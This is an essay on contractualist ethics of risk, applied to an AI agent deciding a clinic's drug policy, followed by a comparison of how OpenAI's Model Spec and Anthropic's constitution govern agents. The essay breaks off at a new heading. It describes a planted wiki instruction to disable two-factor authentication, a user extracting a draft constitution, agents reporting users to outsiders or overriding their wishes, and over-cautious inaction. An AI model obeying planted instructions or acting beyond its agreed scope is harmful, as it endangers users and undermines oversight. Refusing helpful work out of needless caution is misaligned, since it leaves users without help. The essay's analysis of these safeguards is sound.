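Frick's main argument starts with one child, Clara. It would make sense for her to choose vaccine 2 for herself, and if she turned out to be the one in a thousand, she would have no reason to complain. Frick then extends the same gamble to a second child, a third, and so on up to a million. No child gains at another's expense at any step, so it is hard to see what any of them could complain about. Whatever happens, the person who chose vaccine 2 can tell each family that it was the best option for their child given the information available.

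The underlying principle, ex ante Pareto, is that nobody can object to an action that improves everyone's prospects. It is also a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. In 2012, the philosopher Aaron James described the choice between the two perspectives as a dilemma for contractualists. According to Suikkanen, James also takes the ex ante side. Ex ante contractualists disagree with Harsanyi when people's prospects conflict, because they then compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up.

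Adding up expected utilities can't distinguish vaccine 2 from vaccine 3, since both come to 9.99 million. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem by raising the worry about coin tosses that Thoma describes. If there is only one dose of a drug and curing Ann is exactly as good as curing Bob, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin for the dose is just as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. He accepted the axiom for one person's choices but not for choices between people.

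Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, Bob again has no chance, so by the same objection fairness seems to require another toss, and then another. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* describes a reply by Epstein and Segal, who argued in 1992 that chances need to be equal only at one relevant time. On their view, Bob has already had his chance, so a second toss is unnecessary.

Another reply keeps the axioms and describes the outcomes more fully. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) shows how to treat losing out after an even chance as a different outcome from losing out with no chance. Koch and colleagues defended harm aversion in much the same way. The paper also mentions a view that equal chances matter only because they prevent favouritism. On that view, an agent with no favourites has less reason to toss a coin, although patients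 who can't inspect the agent might still want it to.

### Breaking a policy into stages

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it could justify rules that are attractive only in advance. Suppose a rule let hospitals pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. If the research were valuable enough, the rule would improve everyone's prospects on the day it took effect, including those of its future victims.

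Frick replies that each voluntary act in such a policy must be justifiable to each person when someone performs it. Drawing the names might pass this test, but experimenting on an unwilling person whose name was drawn doesn't, because by then she faces certain pain for other people's benefit.

The test matters for an agent that monitors its patients. On the first day, the clinic's agent can truthfully tell each patient that the new drug halves her risk. Suppose a month later, routine blood results show which patients are heading for a bleed. Renewing their prescriptions is a new act, and the odds from the first day do not justify it.

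### Statistical and identified lives

Vaccine 3 differs from vaccine 2 because, in Frick's words, "there is someone whom we know will die". Philosophers use "identified life" for a known victim and "statistical life" for a victim we can predict but not name.

Frick's argument for treating them differently uses the example of a mine. One miner is trapped underground and will almost certainly die without an expensive rescue. The same money, spent on safety, would lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the 100 other people who work there, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because he faces near-certain death, while nobody else can complain of more than two extra percentage points of risk. As Rüger points out, this argument favours an identified person only when her claim is stronger than anyone else's, not merely because we know who she is.

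Adding more miners doesn't change the comparison, because nobody's complaint grows. Yet the safety work would save 20 lives with 1,000 other miners and 20,000 with a million. Frick admits that his view goes too far in such cases. He concludes that justifiability to each person is only one of the things that make an action right, and that a large enough loss of life can outweigh it. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could say the same, and that a theory is hard to test if its defenders bring in general well-being whenever its implications are unwelcome.

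The ex ante view also gives limited protection to the patients at the neighbouring clinic. Their extra 1% risk gives them a weaker complaint than the agent's own patients, who would each miss out on six percentage points if the agent held back, so on this comparison the agent may go ahead. To stop the agent, the neighbouring patients would need another ground for complaint, such as a prior right to the medicine.

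### Somebody is certain to lose

Ex post contractualists think the ex ante view discounts some people's complaints without good reason. Suikkanen describes an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, in which 100 labourers are about to till a field and one of them is certain to hit an unexploded mine. You don't know which one. You can clear the field, but doing so will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. If your complaint about getting pneumonia has a strength of 1, then on the ex ante view each labourer's complaint has a strength of only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so you may leave the mine there. Yet one labourer will suffer ten times as much as you would, and not knowing which one seems a poor reason to divide his complaint by 100.

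Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, develops this thought in a series of cases that Steuwer retells. A government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. If it chooses the first, a Florida man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The second will release dust over California that kills exactly one of its 40 million residents, a person with a particular genetic predisposition. Each Californian's risk is trivial, but it still seems better for Johnson to lose his leg than for someone to die. Otsuka thinks the same if a giant roulette wheel picks the Californian at random.

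In a third version, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one-in-40-million chance of firing. The chance that at least one person dies is then 63%. An ex post contractualist can reduce the victim's complaint according to the chance that nobody dies, since it would be odd to ignore the complaint just because a death is no longer certain.

Frick finds it strange that Clara would have no complaint if she took the gamble alone, but would gain one because a million other children took it too. He suspects that ex post contractualists are covertly aggregating, since they seem to combine the complaints of the different children who might have died.

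### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give an argument that doesn't depend on combining different people's complaints. In their example, Teresa, a stranger, can help two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will otherwise go blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The other would give one boy full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy has an equal chance of getting full sight. The second medicine's expected value for each boy is (1 + 0.65)/2 = 0.825, so a guardian who knew only the odds would choose it.

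Teresa gives some priority to people who are worse off. If she knew whether the second medicine would favour Adam or Bill, she would reject it for the other boy's sake. She can therefore tell that she would reject it with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that rationality requires her to reject it now. Both guardians accept the gamble only because neither knows which boy will lose.

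The argument doesn't apply if Adam is the only patient, because full information would then sometimes favour the gamble. It also assumes that Teresa is a stranger. If each boy had appointed her to serve his expected interests, she might well have good reason to take the gamble. An AI agent acts for one patient when it renews her prescription, but its role is closer to a public official's when it sets a policy for a whole clinic.

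In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for individual women shouldn't advise them to have a test that is bad for them in expectation. But they argue that the Task Force also had a duty to women who would die early of undiagnosed cancer, and so might have had reason to move money from other services into making screening less burdensome, even if that slightly lowered every woman's expected well-being.

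In the original clinic example, full information would always favour the switch, because 50 people would have a serious event instead of 100, whoever they were. The argument becomes an objection to switching only if the new drug's victims end up worse off than anyone would on the old drug.

### Making the boxes opaque

Rüger tests the ex ante view by changing only what the decision-maker can see. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must tell him to shoot at either the ordinary box or the other 25. Shooting at the ordinary box will kill the hostage inside. Shooting at the other 25 will permanently disfigure the hostages in them, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5, but they will all survive. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both ex ante and ex post contractualists will save her.

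Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10 = 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 9.52. Sacrificing the person in the ordinary box improves everybody's prospects, so an ex ante contractualist has to allow it. With 20 hostages instead of 26, everybody's prospects would be better if he shot at the others, and she would be spared. Her life therefore depends on how many other people would suffer a much smaller harm, and contractualists wanted to rule out trades of that kind.

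Frick can reply that the numbers matter only because they affect each person's own odds. That is true, but anyone who thinks Zeta should live when the glass is clear will struggle to explain why opaque glass would mean she should die.

### What ex post contractualism seems to forbid

Air travel kills some people on the ground, large construction projects kill some workers, and vaccines against mild illnesses occasionally kill a child. If a victim's complaint counts in full, it outweighs the convenience any one person gains. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many supposed alternatives to aggregation are really forms of it, and that the rest work only in a few unusual cases and "would rule out all action" if extended to ordinary risky conduct. Bognar, in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, also argues against using contractualism to decide how far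 to restrict contact between people in a public health emergency.

Scanlon relied on the idea that people may carry on with risky activities if they take reasonable precautions. Suikkanen cites another reply, from Sune Holm and Aaron James, who point out that these activities also save lives, since ambulances use the roads and construction workers build hospitals. A ban would therefore leave some people with complaints as strong as those of the accident victims. This is a good defence of road traffic as a whole, but it is less help to an agent deciding whether to send out a van with one person's groceries, unless the principle at issue covers deliveries of every kind, including medicines.

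Group size creates a different difficulty for ex post contractualism. Steuwer imagines that a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical to the water that gives each person an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. There is a good chance that somebody in the state will die, but in Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only about 1%. An ex post contractualist may therefore have to forbid the state government to add the chemical but allow every county to do so, although each resident faces the same risk for the same benefit in either case.

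The clinic has this problem if a bleed is three times as bad as a stroke. Switching still lowers each patient's expected loss, from 0.10 to 0.04 + (3 × 0.01) = 0.07. Suppose the ex post contractualist multiplies each complaint by the chance that anybody will be in a position to make it. For a single patient, the complaint against switching is weighted at 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 and the complaint against keeping the old drug at 0.06, so she switches. With 1,000 patients who face these odds independently, it is practically certain that somebody will be able to make each complaint. The weights are then about 3 and 1, so she keeps the old drug. She switches for up to 34 patients and keeps the old drug for 35 or more. A developer could avoid the restriction by running 1,000 copies of the agent with one patient each.

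Discounting complaints in this way also makes shared risks look harmless. In another of Steuwer's examples, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel, but the gas will probably kill nobody, so even the worst-off person's complaint is discounted to almost nothing. An AI agent's misjudgement about a drug can resemble the gas more than the wheel.

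### Discounting only for real chance

Steuwer's view, which lies between the two sides, is that only objective risk weakens a complaint. Risk is objective when nothing has yet settled the outcome, and epistemic when the outcome is settled but the decision-maker doesn't know it. When someone is about to toss a coin, the risk is objective, but once the coin has landed and she has covered it with her hand, the remaining risk is epistemic.

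The Californian with the genetic predisposition is therefore doomed if the government releases the dust, and has a full complaint against the release, so Steuwer would not allow it. Steuwer would allow the roulette wheel, because no particular Californian is doomed before it spins and each can complain only of a one-in-40-million risk.

Steuwer defends this by asking whom a justification is for. A president who addressed "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" would be speaking to exactly one person, even without knowing her name. But "the Californian who is going to die" doesn't refer to anyone in particular before the wheel spins. Contractualists want actions to be justifiable to each person, and Steuwer argues that only the first speech could offer such a justification.

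In another of Steuwer's examples, a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, but she doesn't know who has which, and she must give them both the same treatment. Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself if she told herself that the treatment with the better odds is in both patients' interests, because she knows that her choice will help one at the other's expense. He adapted the case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, whose *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle isn't completely defined. A treatment can be better for "Deborah" and "Eric" but worse for "the patient with the rarer disease", even though that patient is either Deborah or Eric.

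Steuwer also uses a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who couldn't vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have lived. The base rejected the plan, although it would have doubled the survival rate. Steuwer's explanation is that the plan would have sent particular men to certain death. He thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if nobody had known which planes lacked the fuel.

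Steuwer would let the roulette wheel spin to save Johnson's leg even if it killed ten Californians instead of one, because each person's risk would still be only one in four million. He accepts this uncomfortable implication of his view, though he allows that a large enough number of deaths could override anyone's complaint.

Critics can also ask whether objective risk exists at all, since the laws of physics may determine every outcome in advance. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level of description. A complete history of people and coins wouldn't determine the next toss, even if a complete history of their particles would. He thinks the level of people and their actions is the one that matters morally. This leaves it unclear how much detail to include when describing a patient. Steuwer counts a death from a genetic predisposition as determined beforehand and one from a random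 mutation as bad luck, but many strokes and bleeds probably depend on both biology and chance.

### Counting the harm and the risk

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but adds that having had to live under a risk is also a ground for complaint. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object that Jones endangered him. If it does fire, there are two objections, one to the death and one to the risk.

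In the vaccination case, a child who receives vaccine 1 can object both to the paralysed leg and to the certainty of getting it. A child who dies after receiving vaccine 2 can object to the death, but faced only a 0.1% risk of it. If the risk counts heavily enough relative to the harm that results, the complaint against vaccine 1 is stronger.

A risk can be measured by multiplying the harm by its probability, then given a weight w relative to harm that actually happens. With Rüger's numbers, the complaint against vaccine 1 is 2 + 2w and the complaint against vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01w, so the complaint against vaccine 2 is weaker if w is above about 4. At the clinic, if a bleed is three times as bad as a stroke, the complaint against the old drug is 1 + 0.10w and the complaint against the new one is 3 + 0.07w, so switching is justified only if w is above about 67. An agent with w = 10 would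 choose vaccine 2 and keep the old drug.

Suikkanen presents this flexibility as a strength, since some version of the view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be correct. But a developer needs to know which version to use, and the theory doesn't specify the weight. It also seems odd to count a paralysed leg once as a harm and again as the certainty of that harm.

### The clinic under each view

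The table assumes that the agent must set one policy for all 1,000 patients and that, as in the original example, each patient's biology determines what both drugs would do to her. The ex post column uses the strict version, in which the number of people matters only when the strongest complaints tie.

| What the agent knows | Ex ante (Frick) | Ex post | Objective risk (Steuwer) | Harm and risk (Suikkanen) |
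| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the odds | Switch | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Which 10 will bleed | Keep the old drug | Switch | Switch | Keep the old drug |
| Which 10 will bleed and which 60 will avoid a stroke | Switch | Switch | Switch | Switch |
| Only the odds, with a bleed three times as bad as a stroke | Switch | Keep the old drug | Keep the old drug, unless strokes are serious enough to add up | Depends on the weight given to risk |

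In the second row, treatment would take the 10 known patients from no risk of a bleed to a certain one, while withholding it would deny each of the others a reduction of about six percentage points in stroke risk. Frick's comparison protects the 10. Suikkanen's does too, because he lets people who were certain to suffer a harm object to their greater risk as well as to the harm itself. On the ex post view and on Steuwer's, the 60 patients who will have preventable strokes have full complaints even though nobody can identify them in advance.

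The answer in Steuwer's column changes if biology determines who bleeds but chance determines who has a stroke. The 10 patients who would bleed would still have full complaints against switching, while keeping the old drug would deny each of the others only a small reduction in risk, so the agent should keep it. If chance determines both, switching halves each patient's risk, so the agent should switch.

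### When prediction turns odds into names

An agent with good enough data could move from the first row of the table to the second. Its predictions don't have to be perfect for Frick's verdict to change. Suppose the agent can tell that all 10 future bleeds will occur within a certain group of patients, and that the strokes are spread evenly across the clinic. If the group has 100 members, like the patients with weak kidneys, switching raises each member's risk by four percentage points and lowers everyone else's by six, so the agent may still switch. If it has 50 members, their risk rises by 14 points and the agent must keep the old drug. The verdict changes when the group shrinks to about 83 people.

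More knowledge can then change the verdict back. Once the agent can also name the 60 patients whose strokes the new drug would prevent, those 60 have complaints as strong as those of the 10, and there are more of them. So an ex ante contractualist could approve the switch in January, forbid it in March after a new test for bleeding, and approve it again in June after a new test for strokes, even though neither the drugs nor the patients' bodies had changed.

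This gives developers a reason to choose what their agents find out. A company that wanted to switch drugs could build the stroke test and never build the bleeding test. Frick's position leaves some room for this, because he would allow a vaccine that is certain to fail in some children if identifying them would take too many resources. But that excuse weakens as prediction takes fewer resources, and an agent that already holds every patient's records may be able to run the test with almost no extra work. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are stricter. They hold that if Teresa can, without sacrificing anything, find out which boy will lose, she must do so, and that she can't justify a gamble to him by pointing to ignorance she could easily have avoided.

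Learning who will be harmed isn't always a reason to change a decision, however. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail to protect a different 1,000 unidentified children. The two are equally good, so the doctors pick one at random. If they then learn which children it will fail to protect, switching to the other vaccine would only leave a different 1,000 unprotected. An agent that kept changing its policy to spare whichever patients it had most recently identified would likewise shift the harm to others, and most of it would fall on the patients whose outcomes the agent was worst at predicting.

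On Steuwer's view, the agent's knowledge doesn't change anyone's complaint, but it can show that people had misjudged it. If a model can reliably predict from a blood sample taken before treatment which patients will bleed, the bleeds were never a matter of luck. The patients who bled last year were already bound to bleed on the drug, though everyone then thought it gave each person the same small risk.

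## What AI developers tell their agents to do

Developers have to tell their agents now what to do when an action looks beneficial but might hurt someone, even though philosophers still disagree about whether a patient's bleed was bad luck or was settled in advance by her body. Some developers do this in a public document called a model spec, which describes how a company intends its models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish these documents, although there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

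OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules about who may instruct a model and how far the model may go, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly sets out considerations for Claude to weigh. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. OpenAI rewrote the Spec on 29 October 2026 and admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

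### Whose instructions count

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* calls this ranking the chain of command and places it at the core of the Spec. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels, from the highest authority to the lowest:

- Root: fixed rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override.
- System: OpenAI's own rules for a particular product or type of user, such as teenagers.
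- Developer: instructions from a business that builds an application on the model.
- User: instructions from the person using the application.
- Guideline: defaults that the context can override without anyone saying so.

Web pages, quoted documents and the output of other software have no authority. In one of the Spec's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on her company's internal wiki. An attacker has added an instruction to the page to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should report the suspicious lines and ask her to confirm before it changes anything. Mowshowitz worked from a comparison of the 2026 version with the earlier one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

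The chain of command mostly rules out the simplest of the five answers, that an agent should act whenever the expected benefit is positive. Under the 2025 text, the model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the Spec, but it must never act directly on that aim unless told to. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest how to approach the colleague, but it may not message him itself to resolve the problem, even if doing so might work well.

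The 2025 text also forbids the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for instance by reporting its user to the authorities. An agent that found evidence of a crime in a company's files could therefore decline any work the Spec prohibits, but it could not take the evidence to the police.

People who aren't users or developers have no place in the ranking. The patients at the neighbouring clinic, who would lose their medicine if the agent bought up the supply, have no authority to instruct it. The 2025 text protects them instead by instructing the model to consider third parties' interests when interpreting a request, to prefer methods that cause non-users little disruption and to obey root-level rules against serious harm. But the model has to judge whether an extra 1% risk of a bleed counts as disruption.

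### The agreed scope

Under the 2025 Spec, the scope of autonomy that a user and an agent agree on must cover which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including the money, time and data it may use), and when it must stop and ask.

In the Spec's example, a user wants to visit London from 15 to 18 March and tells the agent to book everything through her saved travel account. Before booking, the agent lists what it thinks she has authorised: flights from San Francisco, preferably non-stop, three nights near Canary Wharf, and local transport, all for at most $4,000 and within 24 hours. She can correct the list or approve it.

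OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with separate fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. If the agent passes work to other agents, they must all work within the same scope and obey any later order to stop. Under this rule, the third robot in Haklidir's hospital example would have received the patient's original limits along with the task.

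The agent may not step outside the scope even when that seems best for the user. "No exceptions apply", according to the 2025 text. The agent should tell the user what it can't do, or what it could do better with wider permission, and wait for her approval.

Following the rule can harm the user. In the case of the user whose home insurance will lapse while she is on a long flight, an agent whose scope covers only her travel bookings would have to let it lapse and leave her a message. If a fire broke out that night, she would have no insurance for the damage, even though the agent had stayed within its scope.

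The user can reduce this downside by agreeing with the agent in advance on how to handle contingencies. She might let it renew any policy that is about to lapse, for up to $500, if it has tried to reach her and she could cancel the next day. OpenAI says a good scope should settle the most important uncertainties about what the user wants, and whether to renew is one of them. But advance agreement requires her to think of the situation beforehand or the agent to ask about it before she boards.

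Users who are constantly asked for permission can get into the habit of approving everything, so the 2025 text also tells the model to avoid unnecessary questions and to assume, unless something suggests otherwise, that a user's goals are much like those of an average, reasonable person. Courts use a similar imagined person to decide which risks a doctor must disclose, and in both cases the standard is a poor fit for people with unusual priorities.

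### Side effects and the email example

The 2025 Spec tells the model not only to stay within the scope but also to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to its purpose. Side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, and sharing sensitive data with a website. If the model must do something irreversible, it should try to back things up first, do a trial run, and keep a record that would let someone else repair any damage.

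In the email example, a user asks the model to clean up her inbox by unsubscribing her from newsletters she doesn't read and deleting promotional emails from the last six months. Although she has clearly authorised the deletions, in the approved response the model warns that mistaken deletions could be hard to undo. It offers to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, then asks whether she agrees. Starting without showing her what will be affected counts as a violation.

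Suppose that 5 of her 3,000 promotional emails contain a voucher or a receipt she will need later. Deleting all 3,000 would lose those five, but archiving them would keep every email and leave the inbox just as tidy. The model can choose the safer option without identifying such emails or estimating how likely they are to exist, as long as an alternative achieves nearly the same result and can be undone.

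Medicine offers fewer such alternatives. The clinic's agent can reverse the switch by prescribing the old drug again, but it can't reverse a bleed or a stroke, so switching and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. Under a rule to minimise the side effects of its own actions, the agent would count the 10 bleeds but ignore the 60 strokes it failed to prevent. The rule would favour whatever the clinic was already doing, as would harm aversion with the current drug as the baseline.

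The 2025 text is more even-handed where it discusses uncertainty about the user's wishes. There, the model should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, which could include harm from doing too little. If nobody is available to clarify, it should make reasonable assumptions and look for an action that is acceptable under any plausible interpretation of the request.

In the 2026 rewrite, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that, according to Anthropic's model Opus, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The change seems reasonable for a person's own inbox, because if she says "delete everything now and don't ask me", she is the one who loses any vouchers in it.

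Her permission shouldn't go as far when the side effects fall on other people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in the new Spec, minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. These values are broad, though, and it's harder to check whether an agent has followed them than whether it asked before deleting a file.

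One related rule that did stay at the root level is that the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Without this rule, an agent that wrongly guessed it was in a simulation could switch a thousand real prescriptions.

### What the user really wants

OpenAI's new Model Spec puts more emphasis on judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The Spec organises its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

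An agent that may look past a user's words to her intent could easily use this as an excuse to overrule her. It could claim that she really wants the new drug, even though she has just refused it. In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against both models that follow instructions only literally and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants.

OpenAI's solution is for the model to help the user think. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it and suggest waiting. But it may not treat its prediction of what she would decide after reflection as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to the position that even a perfect prediction of a patient's answer does not replace asking her, although OpenAI's rule concerns users and a patient may not be one.

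Suppose the clinic's agent has correctly predicted that a patient who refuses the new drug would accept it after thinking about her father's stroke. Under this rule, it may mention the stroke and ask whether that changes her mind. If she still refuses, it must keep her on the old drug.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that several principles would support the same answer in many of its new examples, so the examples don't show the model what to do when principles conflict. That is a serious weakness here, because an action that helps most people and hurts a few puts principles in conflict.

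### What Anthropic asks Claude to weigh

Anthropic published its current style of constitution in January 2026. It contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone to build a biological weapon, which no argument or instruction can override. For almost everything else, Anthropic asks Claude to compare costs and benefits. The considerations relevant to harm include:

- how likely the action is to lead to harm, given the plausible reasons for the request
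- how severe and how reversible the harm would be, and how many people it would affect
- how much difference Claude's help would make
- whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it
- whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only contribute to it from a distance
- how vulnerable the people involved are.

The list combines several of the five answers. Probability and severity determine expected benefit, direct causation resembles harm aversion, and consent is one factor among others rather than a veto. Anthropic attaches no weights to the factors, so two well-informed readers could apply them to the clinic and disagree. One might support the switch because it halves everyone's risk, while the other might oppose it because the patients haven't agreed to it and many are old and ill.

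Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions than when it follows them. The standard is higher for harm Claude causes directly than for harm that comes about through another person's free choice. For example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more to blame than one who does so because the client told him to, even though the client loses the same amount.

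An instruction matters partly because it supplies information. A clinic that tells the agent to switch the drug has presumably considered its patients, and its doctors may know something the agent doesn't. The instruction also leaves a person responsible for the decision. If the agent switches the drug on its own initiative, it has neither that information nor a person responsible for the decision, and nobody may be watching for the bleeds. These reasons are weaker when the instruction is careless, and they don't help a patient at the neighbouring clinic who is harmed by a purchase the agent was told to make.

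An agent held to the higher standard could easily learn to do as little as possible. Anthropic tries to prevent this by insisting that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. Refusing always satisfies the hard constraints, since they only restrict what Claude does, but it can still leave someone without information or help she needed. Anthropic also warns that stopping to wait for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while continuing other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive step.

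### When an agent finds a fraud

Suppose Claude is reconciling a company's accounts and finds strong evidence that the company is defrauding thousands of pensioners. Reporting it could have a very large expected benefit. Under the constitution, Claude may raise the matter with the people it works for and refuse to continue, but for now it should essentially rule out reporting the company to outsiders without authorisation.

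Anthropic thinks that an unauthorised report of severe misconduct could in principle be justified once Claude had exhausted its other options. It rules out such reports because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be very damaging, and society has no arrangements for dealing with unauthorised reports from an AI. An agent that sees only the ledgers may not know that the company has already told its regulator, or that somebody planted the documents to test the agent or to ruin a competitor.

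The two companies reach nearly the same rule for different reasons. OpenAI's 2025 text bars a model from having law enforcement as a goal. Anthropic accepts that reporting might be right in principle, but rules it out until there is better reason to trust Claude's judgment.

The constitution's section on safety involves a similar sacrifice. Anthropic wants Claude not to act in ways that humans can't correct or control, even where doing so would be ethical and would turn out well. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have downsides, accepts them and asks Claude to accept them too. An earlier draft, which a user extracted from Claude in late 2025, similarly said that Claude should be willing to accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, especially in new or unclear situations.

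That is risk aversion, which led one of Alice's assistants to cancel her investment and forgo a trade that could only have helped her. An agent that applied the draft too broadly could likewise pass up a small, certain improvement just because the situation was unfamiliar.

### Purchases, messages and deletions

Developers often turn these general rules into a list of actions that need confirmation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to ask permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases. For some tasks, including sending email, the user had to watch while the agent worked. The agent was also meant to refuse certain high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, even if the user wanted them.

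Google announced similar rules for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. The agent asks the user before it makes a payment, sends a message, signs in with a saved password, or visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. A separate model also checks whether each planned action serves the user's goal. Google shows this model a description of the action but not the web page, so that hidden text on the page can't mislead both models.

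Lists of this kind depend on the type of action and ignore its likely harm. An agent needs approval to buy a $3 coffee, because that is a purchase, but might not need it to decline a calendar invitation to a job interview. A better rule would compare the likely loss with the trouble of asking, but the agent would then have to estimate the loss, and it may be wrong in exactly the cases where confirmation is most useful. Such a rule would also be much harder to test, because engineers would have to check whether the agent asks before every purchase the user would regret, rather than before every purchase.

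### Referring a user to the police

A company sometimes protects other people by acting against a user's wishes. OpenAI's 2025 text forbids the model from reporting anyone, but the company uses automated monitoring to look for policy violations. After human review, it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

The treatment threshold from medicine shows why the review matters. Suppose that in one month the monitoring flags 10,000 users for violent threats, and that 10 of them are about to attack someone. The others are writing thrillers, joking or venting. Suppose also that a referral always prevents an attack, and that preventing an attack does 50 times as much good as a police visit does harm to an innocent user. A referral then does more good than harm on average if the chance of an attack is above 1/(1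 + 50), or about 2%. For a flagged user the chance is only 0.1%, so the company shouldn't refer people based on a flag alone.

Now suppose human reviewers read the conversations and narrow the list to 100 users, including 8 of the 10 attackers. Each person on the list has an 8% chance of attacking, well above the threshold. Referring them all prevents eight attacks and sends the police to 92 people who weren't going to hurt anybody. The two attackers missing from the list go unreported. Like Pauker and Kassirer's diagnostic test, the review can change what the company should do.

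These figures are invented, and nobody outside the company can easily supply real ones. But they illustrate why an agent in a single conversation is poorly placed to decide. It sees only the threat, while a reviewer can look at the account's other conversations and ask a colleague. If the agent could call the police itself, someone could also send them to an enemy's house by typing threats into the enemy's account.

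Requiring the threat to be imminent reduces false alarms, but it also excludes a user who is calmly planning an attack for next spring. That plan may be more serious than an outburst tonight.

All of this concerns a risk to other people. If the user is a danger only to himself, the only reason to override his wishes is his own good, and OpenAI has treated such cases differently. In August 2025 it said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month it announced that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Medical law broadly draws the same line between adults who are capable of making their own decisions and children.

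### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Utah has authorised an AI agent to make medical decisions in a pilot programme for prescription renewals. The agent may renew a prescription when the patient asks, but only if the drug is on a fixed list. This arrangement would be consistent with both companies' rules, since the patient has requested the action and its limits are clear.

The same limits would stop the agent from switching drugs in the 1,000-patient example. It may renew the old drug but not prescribe a different one, even if the new drug would halve the patient's risk. It could still tell a doctor that the new drug seemed better.

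Renewing a prescription can be dangerous, even though it looks cautious because it continues what a doctor began. A drug that suited a patient two years ago may harm her now if her kidneys have weakened or she has started taking something else. The licensing board members who wanted the pilot halted were worried about problems like these.

Utah's main safeguard is a period of human review. Under the plan the state announced, physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the agent worked alone. That is enough to reveal frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the agent makes a serious error in 1% of renewals, the chance that the first 250 contain none is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even a perfect record would leave error rates of up to about 1.2% plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent could therefore pass the review while harming patients as often as the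 new drug in the stroke example, which carries a 1% chance of a bleed. Continuing to check a random sample after the first 250 would help.

OpenAI is more cautious about medical uses of its own models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a November 2026 notice about OpenAI models adapted for healthcare, which can search medical evidence and cite what they find. OpenAI says these models don't replace professional medical judgment. A developer would need permission from someone other than OpenAI to have them do what Utah's agent does.

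### The case for fixed limits

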